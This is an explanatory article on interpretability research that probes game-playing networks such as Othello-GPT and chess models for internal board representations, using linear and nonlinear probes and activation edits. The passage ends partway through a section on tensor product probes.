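# Probing game-playing and navigation networks for internal world models

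## What is an internal world model, and how does one look for it?

An internal world model is a representation, inside a neural network, of the situation that produces the network's inputs. For a network trained on written records of chess games, that situation is a board with pieces on it. For a network that steers a robot through a building, it is the layout of the rooms and the robot's position among them. These networks receive only a list of moves or a stream of sensor readings, not a board or a floor plan, and training adjusts them until they predict the next item well or reach their destination. Researchers test whether a representation of the board or building forms during training by trying to read it from the numbers the network computes, and by changing those numbers to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

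### Surface statistics or a model of the source

The work grew out of a dispute about language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text. Some researchers suspect that these models perform well by storing surface statistics, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as a great many memorized correlations without a model of what produced the text. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recalls an older example of this problem from image recognition, in which a network learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them in the training photographs, and the network apparently came to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It did well on similar photographs but had learned almost nothing about lesions.

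Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), gave the sceptical side its best-known argument. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is a linguistic expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is something outside language. A text corpus contains only the e's, so they argue that no amount of text can teach the relation between the two. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict their replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to actual sticks.

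The opposite view starts from the idea that text carries a lot of information about whatever produced it, so modelling the source is a good way to predict the text. Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who calls text a projection of the world and holds that a network trained to predict enough of it learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. In a 2022 survey Mitchell cites, language-processing researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

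The two camps are arguing about slightly different things. Bender and Koller's claim concerns communicative intent, and they grant that language models learn some reflection of meaning. They also concede that a suitably equipped learner could pick up part of what computer code does from a corpus of it, because the corpus contains tests that pair programs' inputs with expected outputs. Finding a perfect representation of a chessboard inside a network would not refute their main argument, but it would weaken the stronger suspicion, which experiments can test, that the network contains only correlations between tokens.

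The answer may also differ between networks, and between tasks within one network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that shallow heuristics and more structured mechanisms coexist in a single model. There is little theory yet on when to expect each, and Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, still describe the matter as an open problem. They prove that, under mild assumptions, networks trained on several tasks at once and biased towards simple functions recover the hidden variables behind their data, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

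The question matters for safety because people who judge a system want to know how it represents the world, and its answers may not reveal that. If a system gets the right answers by relying on a ruler in the photograph, it will fail when the ruler is missing, and people who checked only its answers will have had no warning.

### Three claims under one name

"World model" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

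The weakest is that the state can be decoded: someone who sees only the network's internal numbers can work out how things stand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this precise. Call the real situation w, the input that the network receives from it o(w), and the internal numbers that the network computes from that input f(o(w)). Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the situation, such as which piece stands on which square. Then the network contains a model of the situation if there is some simple function g for which

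g(f(o(w))) = φ(w).

In words, the equation means that reading the network's internal activations gives the same description as looking at the board. Real networks satisfy it only approximately. The state representation is the part of a world model that describes how things are now.

A second claim, that the network uses the information one can decode from it, does not follow from the equation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the internal numbers might fall into two groups, with the board encoded in one and the rest of the network using only the other. One could then decode the board even though it contributed nothing to the output.

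The most demanding claim is that the network also represents how the state changes. That requires a transition model, the part of a world model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Mitchell notes that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, "world model" usually means a transition model. Planning depends on one, because an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to compare them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave it out of their definition, so a network can have a world model in their sense without being able to simulate a move. Mitchell also cites Jacob Andreas of MIT, who distinguishes a map of the solar system from an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) and from a gravitational simulator. All three are models, but only the simulator could predict what would happen if the sun were heavier.

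Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) uses a parable to show how the evidence for these claims differs. A crow sits outside a window where two friends play the board game Othello, calling their moves aloud. It cannot see the board, yet it begins to call out legal moves. The friends then find birdseed on the windowsill laid out like their current position, which corresponds to decoding the state. When one of them secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, so it must be using them. The crow also nudges a seed into place after each move, which suggests that it has a transition model, but a snapshot of a network's internal numbers would not show this kind of updating.

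### What outputs alone can show

Before anyone looked inside a game-playing network for a representation of the board, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested how well a network could predict legal moves. They trained a 12-layer language model from scratch on only 200,000 chess games. Their notation writes each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so "f1b5" takes the piece on f1 to b5. To test the model, they gave it the first moves of a game and one starting square, after which the next token had to be an ending square. For example, after the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, a white bishop stands on f1 and can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model is given f1 and predicts g1, it is evidently not tracking that the piece is a bishop.

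The researchers ran this test on 1,000 game openings of 51 to 100 moves, none of which appeared in the training data. The network's top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time when they prompted it with the piece the player actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when they prompted it with another movable piece. With only 15,000 training games, accuracy for the piece actually moved fell to 74.0%. In another version, they inserted letters for the piece types at random during training, so that at test time they could prompt the network with the letter N to get the square of a knight. With the full training set, this network named a correct square every time for the type of piece about to move, and 99.6% of the time for other types.

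A memorized table of games cannot explain these strong results, because the openings were new. The network was weaker at listing every legal option. When a piece had, say, five legal squares, on average about 86% of the network's top five predictions were legal. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the training games, in which people play sensible moves and not just any legal ones.

They stayed with outputs because training a separate reader for each property takes time, and a complicated reader can itself influence the conclusion. But this left open how the network represents the board internally. It might hold the whole board after every move, work out where the bishop stands only when a prompt calls for it, or combine many partial rules that nearly always agree with the board. Correct outputs are compatible with all of these. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the extreme case of a program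 that predicts tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a lookup table. Few people would say such a program has a model of the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took up the question of internal representation with Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves.

### Where the numbers are

The networks in these experiments are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, a character, a move) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total at each position in the sequence is called the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while the other parts work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position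 into a probability for each possible next token.

The numbers a network computes as it processes an input are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was already there, and a researcher can inspect the stream after any layer.

Recurrent networks, which matter for the work on navigation, read their input one step at a time and keep a memory vector that they update with each new input. Earlier inputs can affect the output only through that vector. A transformer can go back to the entire move list at each step. Toshniwal and colleagues saw the difference in chess, where 97.7% of the transformer's predictions were legal, compared with 93.4% for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Because the transformer could reconstruct the position from scratch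 every time, a correct board in its activations does not imply that it has a rule for getting from one board to the next.

### Reading the state with a probe

A probe is a small model trained on a frozen network's activations to predict a chosen property, such as whether an Othello square is black, white or empty. The procedure goes like this:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
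2. Run it on many inputs and record the activations at one layer, together with the correct label for each input. In a board game, a short program can replay the moves and supply the labels. Language is harder. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a probe for politicians: unless the contrasting examples include other people, it may learn to detect persons.
3. Fit the probe to these pairs of activations and labels.
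4. Test it on pairs that it did not see during fitting. Li, Hopkins and colleagues held back a fifth of theirs.
5. Do all of this again with an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random. Even random weights pass on some information about the input, so the result of interest is the gap between the two probes. (Later researchers added stricter controls.)

A linear probe only takes weighted sums of activations. For a square with three possible states its prediction is

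softmax(Wx),

where x is the vector of activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each state. Each row gives a weighted sum, which serves as that state's score. The softmax function exponentiates the three scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. A row of W is also a direction in the space of activations, and the further x lies along it, the higher the score for that state.

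A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of its own:

softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

Here W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results into scores. The ReLU step can determine whether a probe succeeds. Suppose a network has two activations that are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a square is black and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is white. No straight line separates the two colours, so a linear probe fails. A nonlinear probe succeeds every time by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which equals 2 for black and 0 for white. But the probe is comparing the two numbers, and the network may never make that comparison itself.

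This is why success with a more powerful probe is weaker evidence of a world model. The list of moves in the network's input determines the board, so a sufficiently complicated probe could work out the board from the moves itself. Its success would show that the network had kept the information, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe, but hardly anything about what the network had computed.

### Changing the state with an intervention

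To find out whether the network uses the decoded state, researchers perform an intervention. They alter the activations so that the probe decodes a different state, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match the new state.

Another toy example, again with invented numbers, shows the steps. A network has two activations, and a linear probe for one square has the rows (2, 0) for black, (−2, 0) for white and (0, 2) for empty. On some input the activations are x = (1.0, 0.2). The scores are then 2, −2 and 0.4, which softmax turns into 82% black, 1.5% white and 16.5% empty, so the probe predicts black. To make it predict white, we move the activations in the direction from the black row to the white row. Adding half the difference between the rows (white minus black), which is (−2, 0), gives (−1.0, 0.2). The scores become −2, 2 and 0.4, and the probe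 now predicts white with 82%. The second activation is unchanged, so anything else the network stores there is intact.

So far, the push has changed only the probe's reading. Suppose the later layers score a move that is legal only if the square is white, and they do so by multiplying the first activation by −3. The push then raises the score from −3 to 3, and the network begins to predict the move. If the later layers instead multiply the second activation by 3, the score stays at 0.6 and the network's prediction doesn't change, even though the probe was just as accurate as in the first case.

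Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a real experiment of this kind from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and then fixed its value while the network wrote. The network produced negative text when the value was zero and positive text when it was one. The neuron explains the text's sentiment but little else about it, since it does not determine which character comes next.

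With a nonlinear probe there is no single direction to push along. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, but applied it to the activations and left the probe's weights alone:

x′ = x − η ∂L/∂x.

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired state, and η sets the size of the step. In a transformer, later layers fetch information again from earlier positions, which still carry the original game, and this can undo an edit made at one layer. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the last.

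## Does a network trained only on Othello moves track the board?

Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorize. Othello also suits the question because a disc can change colour many times after a player puts it down, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

### The rules of the game

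Black and White play on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a letter gives the row (A is at the top) and a digit gives the column. The game starts with four discs in the centre, Black's on D4 and E5 and White's on D5 and E4. Black moves first.

The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require every new disc to outflank at least one of the opponent's discs. A new disc outflanks one or more opposing discs when they form an unbroken row, column or diagonal between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The player must flip every outflanked disc, in all directions, even when it would be better not to. A player who can't outflank anything forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs on the board wins.

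Suppose Black opens with F4. White's disc on E4 now lies between F4 and D4, so it turns black. White has only D5 left, and three legal replies:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | | |
| **D** | legal | black | white | |
| **E** | | black | black | |
| **F** | legal | black | legal | |
| **G** | | | | |

Suppose Black opens with F4, turning the white disc on E4 black. White can reply with D3, which outflanks D4, F3, which outflanks E4 along a diagonal, or F5, which outflanks E5. If White plays F3, E4 turns white again. E4 has then changed colour twice in two moves, although neither player has placed a disc there and the record of the game contains only F4 and F3.

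Some of the board is easy to recover from a list of moves. A square is occupied if it is in the centre or if a player has already moved there, and Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the input. The colours are much harder to recover, because each one depends on the order of the moves and on what surrounded the square at the time. The list also omits who made each move. Players usually alternate, but a forfeited turn leaves no entry, so two consecutive moves can belong to the same player without any indication.

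### Training on moves alone

Othello-GPT is a small GPT-style transformer. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and no token for "black", "white" or "pass". It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its residual stream is a vector of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which re-examined the network, gives the total as 25.3 million parameters. All of them start at random values, including the vectors that represent the squares, so nothing in the untrained network reflects that C4 lies just below B4. Training rewards the network only for giving a high probability to the move that came next.

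Li and colleagues trained separate copies of the network on two collections of games. The championship collection contains about 140,000 games between strong human players, and they kept a fifth of these for testing. They generated the synthetic collection by choosing legal moves at random, producing 20 million games for training and nearly 3.8 million for testing.

Random games don't teach a network to win, but they suit this experiment because any legal move may come next. To predict the next move as well as possible, a network must spread its probability over all the legal moves and give none to the rest, so its output shows which moves it treats as legal. The chess network of Toshniwal and colleagues had trouble listing every legal move, probably because it learned from people's sensible moves instead.

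To measure how well the networks had learned the rules, the researchers checked whether each network's most probable next move was legal at every move of the test games. The synthetic network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, the championship network's 5.17%, and an untrained network's 93.29%. The synthetic network was trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the championship network, and the games were also of a different kind, so the comparison can't show whether the number or the kind of games accounts for its lower error rate.

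Requiring only that the top prediction be legal is a fairly lenient standard, since the network has to find just one of the available moves. Cao and colleagues instead measured the total probability that the synthetic network assigned to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stays low but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move, the last one the network can predict. Sampling moves from its predictions, rather than always taking the top one, would therefore occasionally produce an illegal move, mostly near the end.

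To test whether the network had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million new games that left out a quarter of the game tree. Black has four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, and none of the new games opened with C5. This copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on test sequences it had never seen.

This rules out recall of whole move sequences, but not every alternative to an internal model of the board. C5 still occurs later in games with other openings, so the network had plenty of practice with that token. Li and colleagues also note that a game opening with C5 can reach the same position as games with other openings. They considered this acceptable because the network receives only moves, so a familiar position reached by an unfamiliar sequence is still a new input. But a network that had learned many partial rules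 about which squares become playable after which moves might also succeed on games with the missing opening. The researchers had to examine the activations to tell whether the network relied on such rules or represented the board.

### Reading the board from the activations

Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained probes on the activations after each layer, always at the position of the latest move. As Li explains in The Gradient, a separate probe classifies each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, because the board is about half empty for much of the game.

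The table gives each kind of probe's error rate at whichever layer it did best, next to the illegal-move rates from above.

| Network | Illegal top predictions | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, or about 13 wrong squares per board. This was only about six percentage points better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes on the network trained on synthetic games got about one square wrong per board. Li and colleagues concluded that the network does represent the board, but not in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) revised that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which found that linear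 probes work almost perfectly if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

The nonlinear probes' own computation can't fully explain the low error rate on the synthetic network, because the same kind of probe still misclassifies a quarter of the squares on the untrained network. Switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe improves accuracy by barely more than one percentage point on the untrained network, but by almost 19 points on the synthetic network. Training has therefore made the colours much easier to recover from the activations. The raw accuracy is still hard to interpret, because Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached 80% from a record of who placed each disc, without computing any flips.

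The probes also read the board more accurately after several layers of computation than after the first. In the synthetic network, nonlinear probes misread 11.3% of squares after the first layer, 4.8% after the third, 2.4% after the fifth and 1.7% after the seventh. The error rises to 4.6% after the eighth and last layer. A plausible reason is that this layer feeds directly into the scores for the next move, so the network no longer needs the full board. In the championship network, the probes are most accurate after the fourth layer. Li and colleagues fitted the probes 100 times and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance variation in the fitting can't explain these differences.

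The accuracy of moderate-sized probes also depended on how long a square had been in its current state. It was highest for squares that had held their state for some time, and lower for those that had just changed or had stayed the same for many moves. A program that kept an exact board and updated it after each move would not show this pattern. Whatever information the network holds about the board is accurate enough to be useful, but it isn't exact.

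Another piece of evidence concerns the arrangement of the squares. Each probe's final set of weights can serve as a vector for its square. Li and colleagues reduced these 64 vectors to three dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which they vary most, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the lines form a recognizable grid, curved like a cloth draped over a ball. This is weaker evidence than the error rates. Probes on an untrained network also gave a jumbled version of the grid, and Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may arise simply because neighbouring squares tend to have related states.

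Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that these models learn to play and also infer the board.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues applied the gradient method described in the previous section to test whether the network uses the board state that the probes decode. In each case, they chose a square and a new state for it, such as making E4 white, and adjusted only the activation vector at the latest move.

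The network can undo an edit made at a single layer. In one case from the paper, the researchers changed C4 to black at the fifth layer, and the probe read black. One layer later it read the original colour again, because the attention heads had brought in information from the earlier moves. When the researchers repeated the edit at the following layers, the probe kept reading black.

The full procedure therefore repeats the edit at each layer up to the last, and the starting layer matters. In the early layers the network hasn't yet formed a reliable representation of the board, so the probe is a poor guide to how to change it. If the edits start very late, the probe decodes the new board, but the network has too little computation left to turn it into new move predictions. Starting at the fourth layer gave the best results. This takes five edits, so after 20 moves the procedure changes five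 of the network's 160 activation vectors (eight layers times 20 positions).

Because one vector encodes all 64 squares, editing it to change E4 might also disturb the others. Li and colleagues tried penalizing changes to what the probes read elsewhere on the board. Across nine penalty strengths, errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 per case with no clear pattern, compared with 0.22 without the penalty. It seems that the edits were already fairly local, or at least that the probes' readings gave no useful way to make them more local.

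### Scoring an edit

Return to the game in which Black has opened with F4. White's legal moves are D3, F3 and F5. Now edit the network's activations so that the probe reads E4 as white, as though Black had placed the disc without flipping anything. On that board White would have five legal moves:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | legal | | |
| **D** | legal | black | white | |
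| **E** | | white | black | legal |
| **F** | | black | legal | |
| **G** | | legal | | |

F3 has become illegal because E4 no longer holds a black disc for White to outflank. C4, E6 and G4 have become legal because White can now outflank the black discs between those squares and the white disc on E4. D3 and F5 are legal on both boards.

These last two moves show why checking only the network's top prediction wouldn't be enough. If the top prediction after the edit were D3, it would be legal whether or not the edit had worked. The scoring rule instead compares all N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. Each illegal move among the network's N counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from them.

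Here N is 5. If the network's top five moves are C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4, the score is zero errors. If the top five still include F3 in place of G4, the score is two, one error for including F3 and one for leaving out G4. Errors always come in pairs because both lists have the same length. A network unaffected by the edit would put D3, F3 and F5 at the top and fill the other two places with moves to which it gives almost no probability. It would make between two and six errors, depending on which moves those were.

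Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edited boards that a legal game could reach and 1,000 that no legal game could. After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Its original predictions, scored against the legal moves of the edited boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors. These baselines are low because changing one disc alters the list of legal moves by only about two squares on average, so the largest possible improvement was less than three errors per case. An average of 0.12 is still very good. Over 1,000 boards it amounts to about 60 misplaced moves, so the network's list must have been exactly right on at least about 940 of them. Nanda and colleagues used the same scoring rule and reported nearly the same figures for this method, 0.12 errors with the edits and 2.72 without.

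The unreachable boards are the harder test because they rule out one way the network could succeed without tracking a board. Suppose it had stored typical continuations for many kinds of game. An edit might then push the activations towards those of a different game that leads to the edited board, and the network's predictions would fit that board because they continued that game. No game leads to an unreachable board, so this explanation wouldn't work there. Kenneth Li gives the example of a board with two separate blocks of discs, which can't arise because every new disc has to touch an existing one.

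The edited board in the example above is also unreachable. A board has five discs only after the first move, and any legal first move leaves Black with four discs and White with one. Here Black has three and White two. No sequence of moves in the training data could produce this position, so if the network predicts C4, E6 and G4, it must be combining the states of individual squares in a way that carries over to new arrangements.

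The gradient steps are chosen only to change the probe's reading of a disc, without using any information about which moves are legal. So when the move predictions change just as the rules of Othello require, that agreement comes from the network's later layers. This supports the second of the three claims about world models, that the network uses the state a probe can decode from it. However, the experiment tests only the next move. It doesn't show whether the network would carry an edited disc forward through several turns, flipping it when a player outflanks it, so it provides little evidence about a transition model.

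### Latent saliency maps

The same edits can help explain a single prediction. Li and colleagues pick a move that the network favours and record its probability. They then go through the occupied squares one at a time, edit the disc on that square to the other colour, and record the probability of the same move again. A square's score is the difference,

S = p₀ − pₛ,

where p₀ is the probability before the edit and pₛ the probability after editing square s. Colouring the board by these scores gives a latent saliency map. Saliency maps usually show how much each part of a network's input matters to its output. The input here is a list of moves, but the map shows the importance of squares on a board that the network never receives.

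In the first diagram, White has three legal moves, including F3, and a perfect predictor would give each a probability of one third. Editing E4 to white makes F3 illegal, so F3's probability drops to zero and E4 gets a score of one third. Editing D4 to white leaves F3 legal but gives White four legal moves, so F3's probability drops only to one quarter and D4 gets a score of one twelfth. The published maps subtract the board's average score from each square's score, which makes such differences easier to see.

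For the synthetic network, the maps pick out almost exactly the discs that make the move legal, so someone who knew Othello could guess from them what the network had learned to do. When a white move would outflank two black discs in a row, the maps highlight only the disc nearer the move. If that disc turns white, the move no longer outflanks anything. If the farther one turns white, the move is still legal because the nearer disc still lies between two white ones. The method changes one square at a time, so it can miss discs that matter only in combination. For example, when a move outflanks discs along several lines, editing any one disc may have little effect because the other lines keep the move legal.

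The championship network's maps are different. The discs that make a move legal usually score high, but so do many others across the board. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned something about good moves, which depend on the whole position. This explanation fits the training data, which came from games between people trying to win. But the probes for this network misclassify more than five times as many squares as those for the synthetic network. Edits guided by them are therefore probably less precise, which may account for some of the high scores scattered across the maps.

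## In what form is the Othello board stored?

Li and colleagues could read the board reliably only with nonlinear probes, and that result had two possible explanations. The network might store each square's colour in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or it might store simpler facts as directions, which the probe's hidden layer combined into colours. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the second explanation was more likely. Transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which take weighted sums, so later layers can use a fact immediately if it is stored as a direction.

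### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games, but changed the labels. An absolute encoding describes each square as black, white or empty. A relative encoding describes it as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the perspective of the player to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is.

The two encodings change in different ways as a game goes on. In the opening from the previous section, Black plays F4 and White replies with F3, which turns E4 from black to white:

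| Square | After F4, White to move | After F3, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D5 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E4 | black, yours | white, yours |

The move flipped E4, which kept its relative label, and changed the relative labels of D4 and D5 without flipping them. On every turn, unless a player forfeits, the flipped discs stay "yours" and all the others already on the board switch labels.

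Labelling discs as "mine" or "yours", rather than black or white, suits the task of predicting legal moves. If we swap the colour of every disc and the player to move, the legal moves stay the same. With relative labels, a single rule therefore covers both players: a move is legal if a line runs from the empty square through one or more of "yours" to one of "mine". The network would need separate versions of this rule for Black and White if it used absolute labels.

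Nanda and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each layer and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. The table shows the best accuracy of each kind of probe.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy | Wrong squares per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% | 16 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.8 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 0.3 |

The linear probe with relative labels is more accurate than even the nonlinear probe, although it can compute much less. Its accuracy rises from 94.8% at the second measuring point to a peak of 99.6%. With absolute labels, the linear probe's accuracy stays between 74.4% and 75.0% from the second measuring point to the last, so further computation by the network doesn't help it. Always choosing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

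The baseline from a linear probe on an untrained network is less useful, probably because the probe was badly fitted. It never got above 37%, while always answering "empty" would score about 47%, since on average 30 of the 64 squares are empty. Li and colleagues had reached about 73% on their untrained network. The 61.8% figure is a fairer comparison.

### Why a weighted sum can't recover the colour

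A small example shows how a network can hold everything needed to work out a disc's colour while a linear probe for colour still fails. Take an occupied square. Let r be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then r times p:

| To move | Disc | r | p | r × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
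| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the network stores r and p as two directions. A linear probe can only compute a sum such as

ar + bp + c,

and answer "black" when the result is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives 2c > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, and adding these gives 2c < 0. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both. A linear probe for r, on the other hand, only has to set a to 1 and the other two to 0.

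A nonlinear probe can recover the colour because its hidden layer can compare r with p, as in the first section's example with two activations. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues did something like this, extracting whose disc it was and who was to move, then combining the two.

The best weighted sum in this example gets three of the four cases right, but that doesn't explain the measured 75.0%, because the measured figure includes empty squares and the four cases may not be equally common. Garg offers a better account of what the linear probe for colour picks up. He gave a linear probe a record of who placed each disc, then added the network's activations. Adding them changed accuracy by −0.1 percentage points with absolute labels and raised it by 18 points with relative labels. The linear probe for colour therefore seems to recover little more than who placed each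 disc, while the probe for relative labels also recovers the effect of the flips.

### How Nanda found the right labels

Nanda found the relative encoding by looking at individual neurons, not by trying out different labels. He noticed that some neurons became active on every other move, on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. One neuron in layer 5 responded on Black's turns when a certain square was white and the next square along the diagonal was black. On White's turns it responded to the opposite colours. In both cases, the first square held an opponent's piece and the second held a piece belonging to the player whose turn it was.

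He then fitted one linear probe to Black's turns and another to White's, and each was almost perfectly accurate. The probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns once he swapped its black and white answers, though it was less accurate in the corners. The directions of the two probes were nearly exact opposites. A single linear probe for colour therefore fails when it has to cover all turns, because the direction that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next, and the two kinds of example cancel out.

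Experts had disagreed about what he would find. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colours from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original Othello-GPT paper and later co-authored the paper that showed the representation was linear, had expected it to be truly nonlinear.

A probe tests the experimenter's choice of labels as well as the network. When a linear probe fails, the network does not store the labelled property as a direction, but it may store a closely related property that way. Nanda and colleagues call the risk of choosing the wrong labels "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white were the wrong labels for this network, though they are the obvious categories to someone looking at a board. The nonlinear probes had correctly shown that the information was present, and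 were misleading only about its form. There is no general method for finding the right labels in advance, and in a less symmetrical domain than Othello it may be much harder to notice that the first choice was wrong.

### Editing the board by adding a vector

If each state of each square has its own direction, changing the board should take no more than adding a vector:

x′ = x + αw.

Here x is the residual stream, w is the probe's direction for the new state of the chosen square, and α sets how far we move x along w. In the position after F4, White is to move, so the black disc on E4 is "yours". To turn it white, we add the direction for "E4 is mine". If the network uses this direction, its five most probable moves should become C4, D3, E6, F5 and G4, the legal moves on the edited board in the previous section.

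Intervening with a fixed vector is a stricter test than the gradient method of Li and colleagues. Gradient descent calculates a new change for every position, and it can adjust all 512 numbers of the residual stream until the probe gives the desired output. Some of those changes might work for reasons unrelated to how the network normally represents a board. The vector for "E4 is mine" at a given layer is the same in every game, so it is much less likely to work for such reasons.

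Nanda and colleagues used 1,000 test cases and the scoring rule described earlier. They also tried a second kind of edit, erasing a disc by pushing towards "empty". The table gives the average number of errors per case.

| | No edit | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two methods work about equally well for flipping. Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.10 means that the predicted moves were exactly right in at least 950 of the 1,000 cases. For erasing, they were exactly right in at least 990. Erasing also tests the network on situations that no sequence of moves could produce, since discs never leave the board in Othello. An erased square can become playable again, although no game in the training data contains the same move twice.

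Nanda and colleagues added the vectors at several layers because the network's predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from before the edit may survive in the residual stream and affect later layers. Suppose the stream has a value of −3 along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for E4, where negative means "yours". An edit adds 4, bringing the value to +1. If the next two layers each compute from the earlier moves that E4 is "yours" and each add −1, the value falls to −1, which undoes the edit. Adding the vector again at those layers keeps the value positive. Another possible reason they give is a form of self-repair seen in language models, in which later components partly make up for a change to earlier ones. They did not test which explanation is right.

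In his first trials, Nanda edited the residual stream after only one middle layer, reversing the sign of its component along the relevant direction. This often worked, but some cases needed a larger edit or one made a layer earlier, and the newly legal moves tended to get lower scores than moves that were legal all along. He tested individual examples, so there is no error rate to compare with the table.

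### Squares and states as separate parts

The relative probes give 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. A plain list of these directions doesn't show how they are related. For example, "E4 is mine" and "E4 is empty" concern the same square, while "E4 is mine" and "E5 is mine" concern the same state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such connections.

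They used an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Give each square s a vector uₛ and each state c a vector v_c. To record that a square has a certain state, multiply every number in the square's vector by every number in the state's vector, which gives a small table of products. Then add up the tables for all the squares. The result is one matrix, B, that holds the whole board. The probe computes B from the activations by weighted sums, and it scores each combination of square and state as

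uₛᵀ B v_c.

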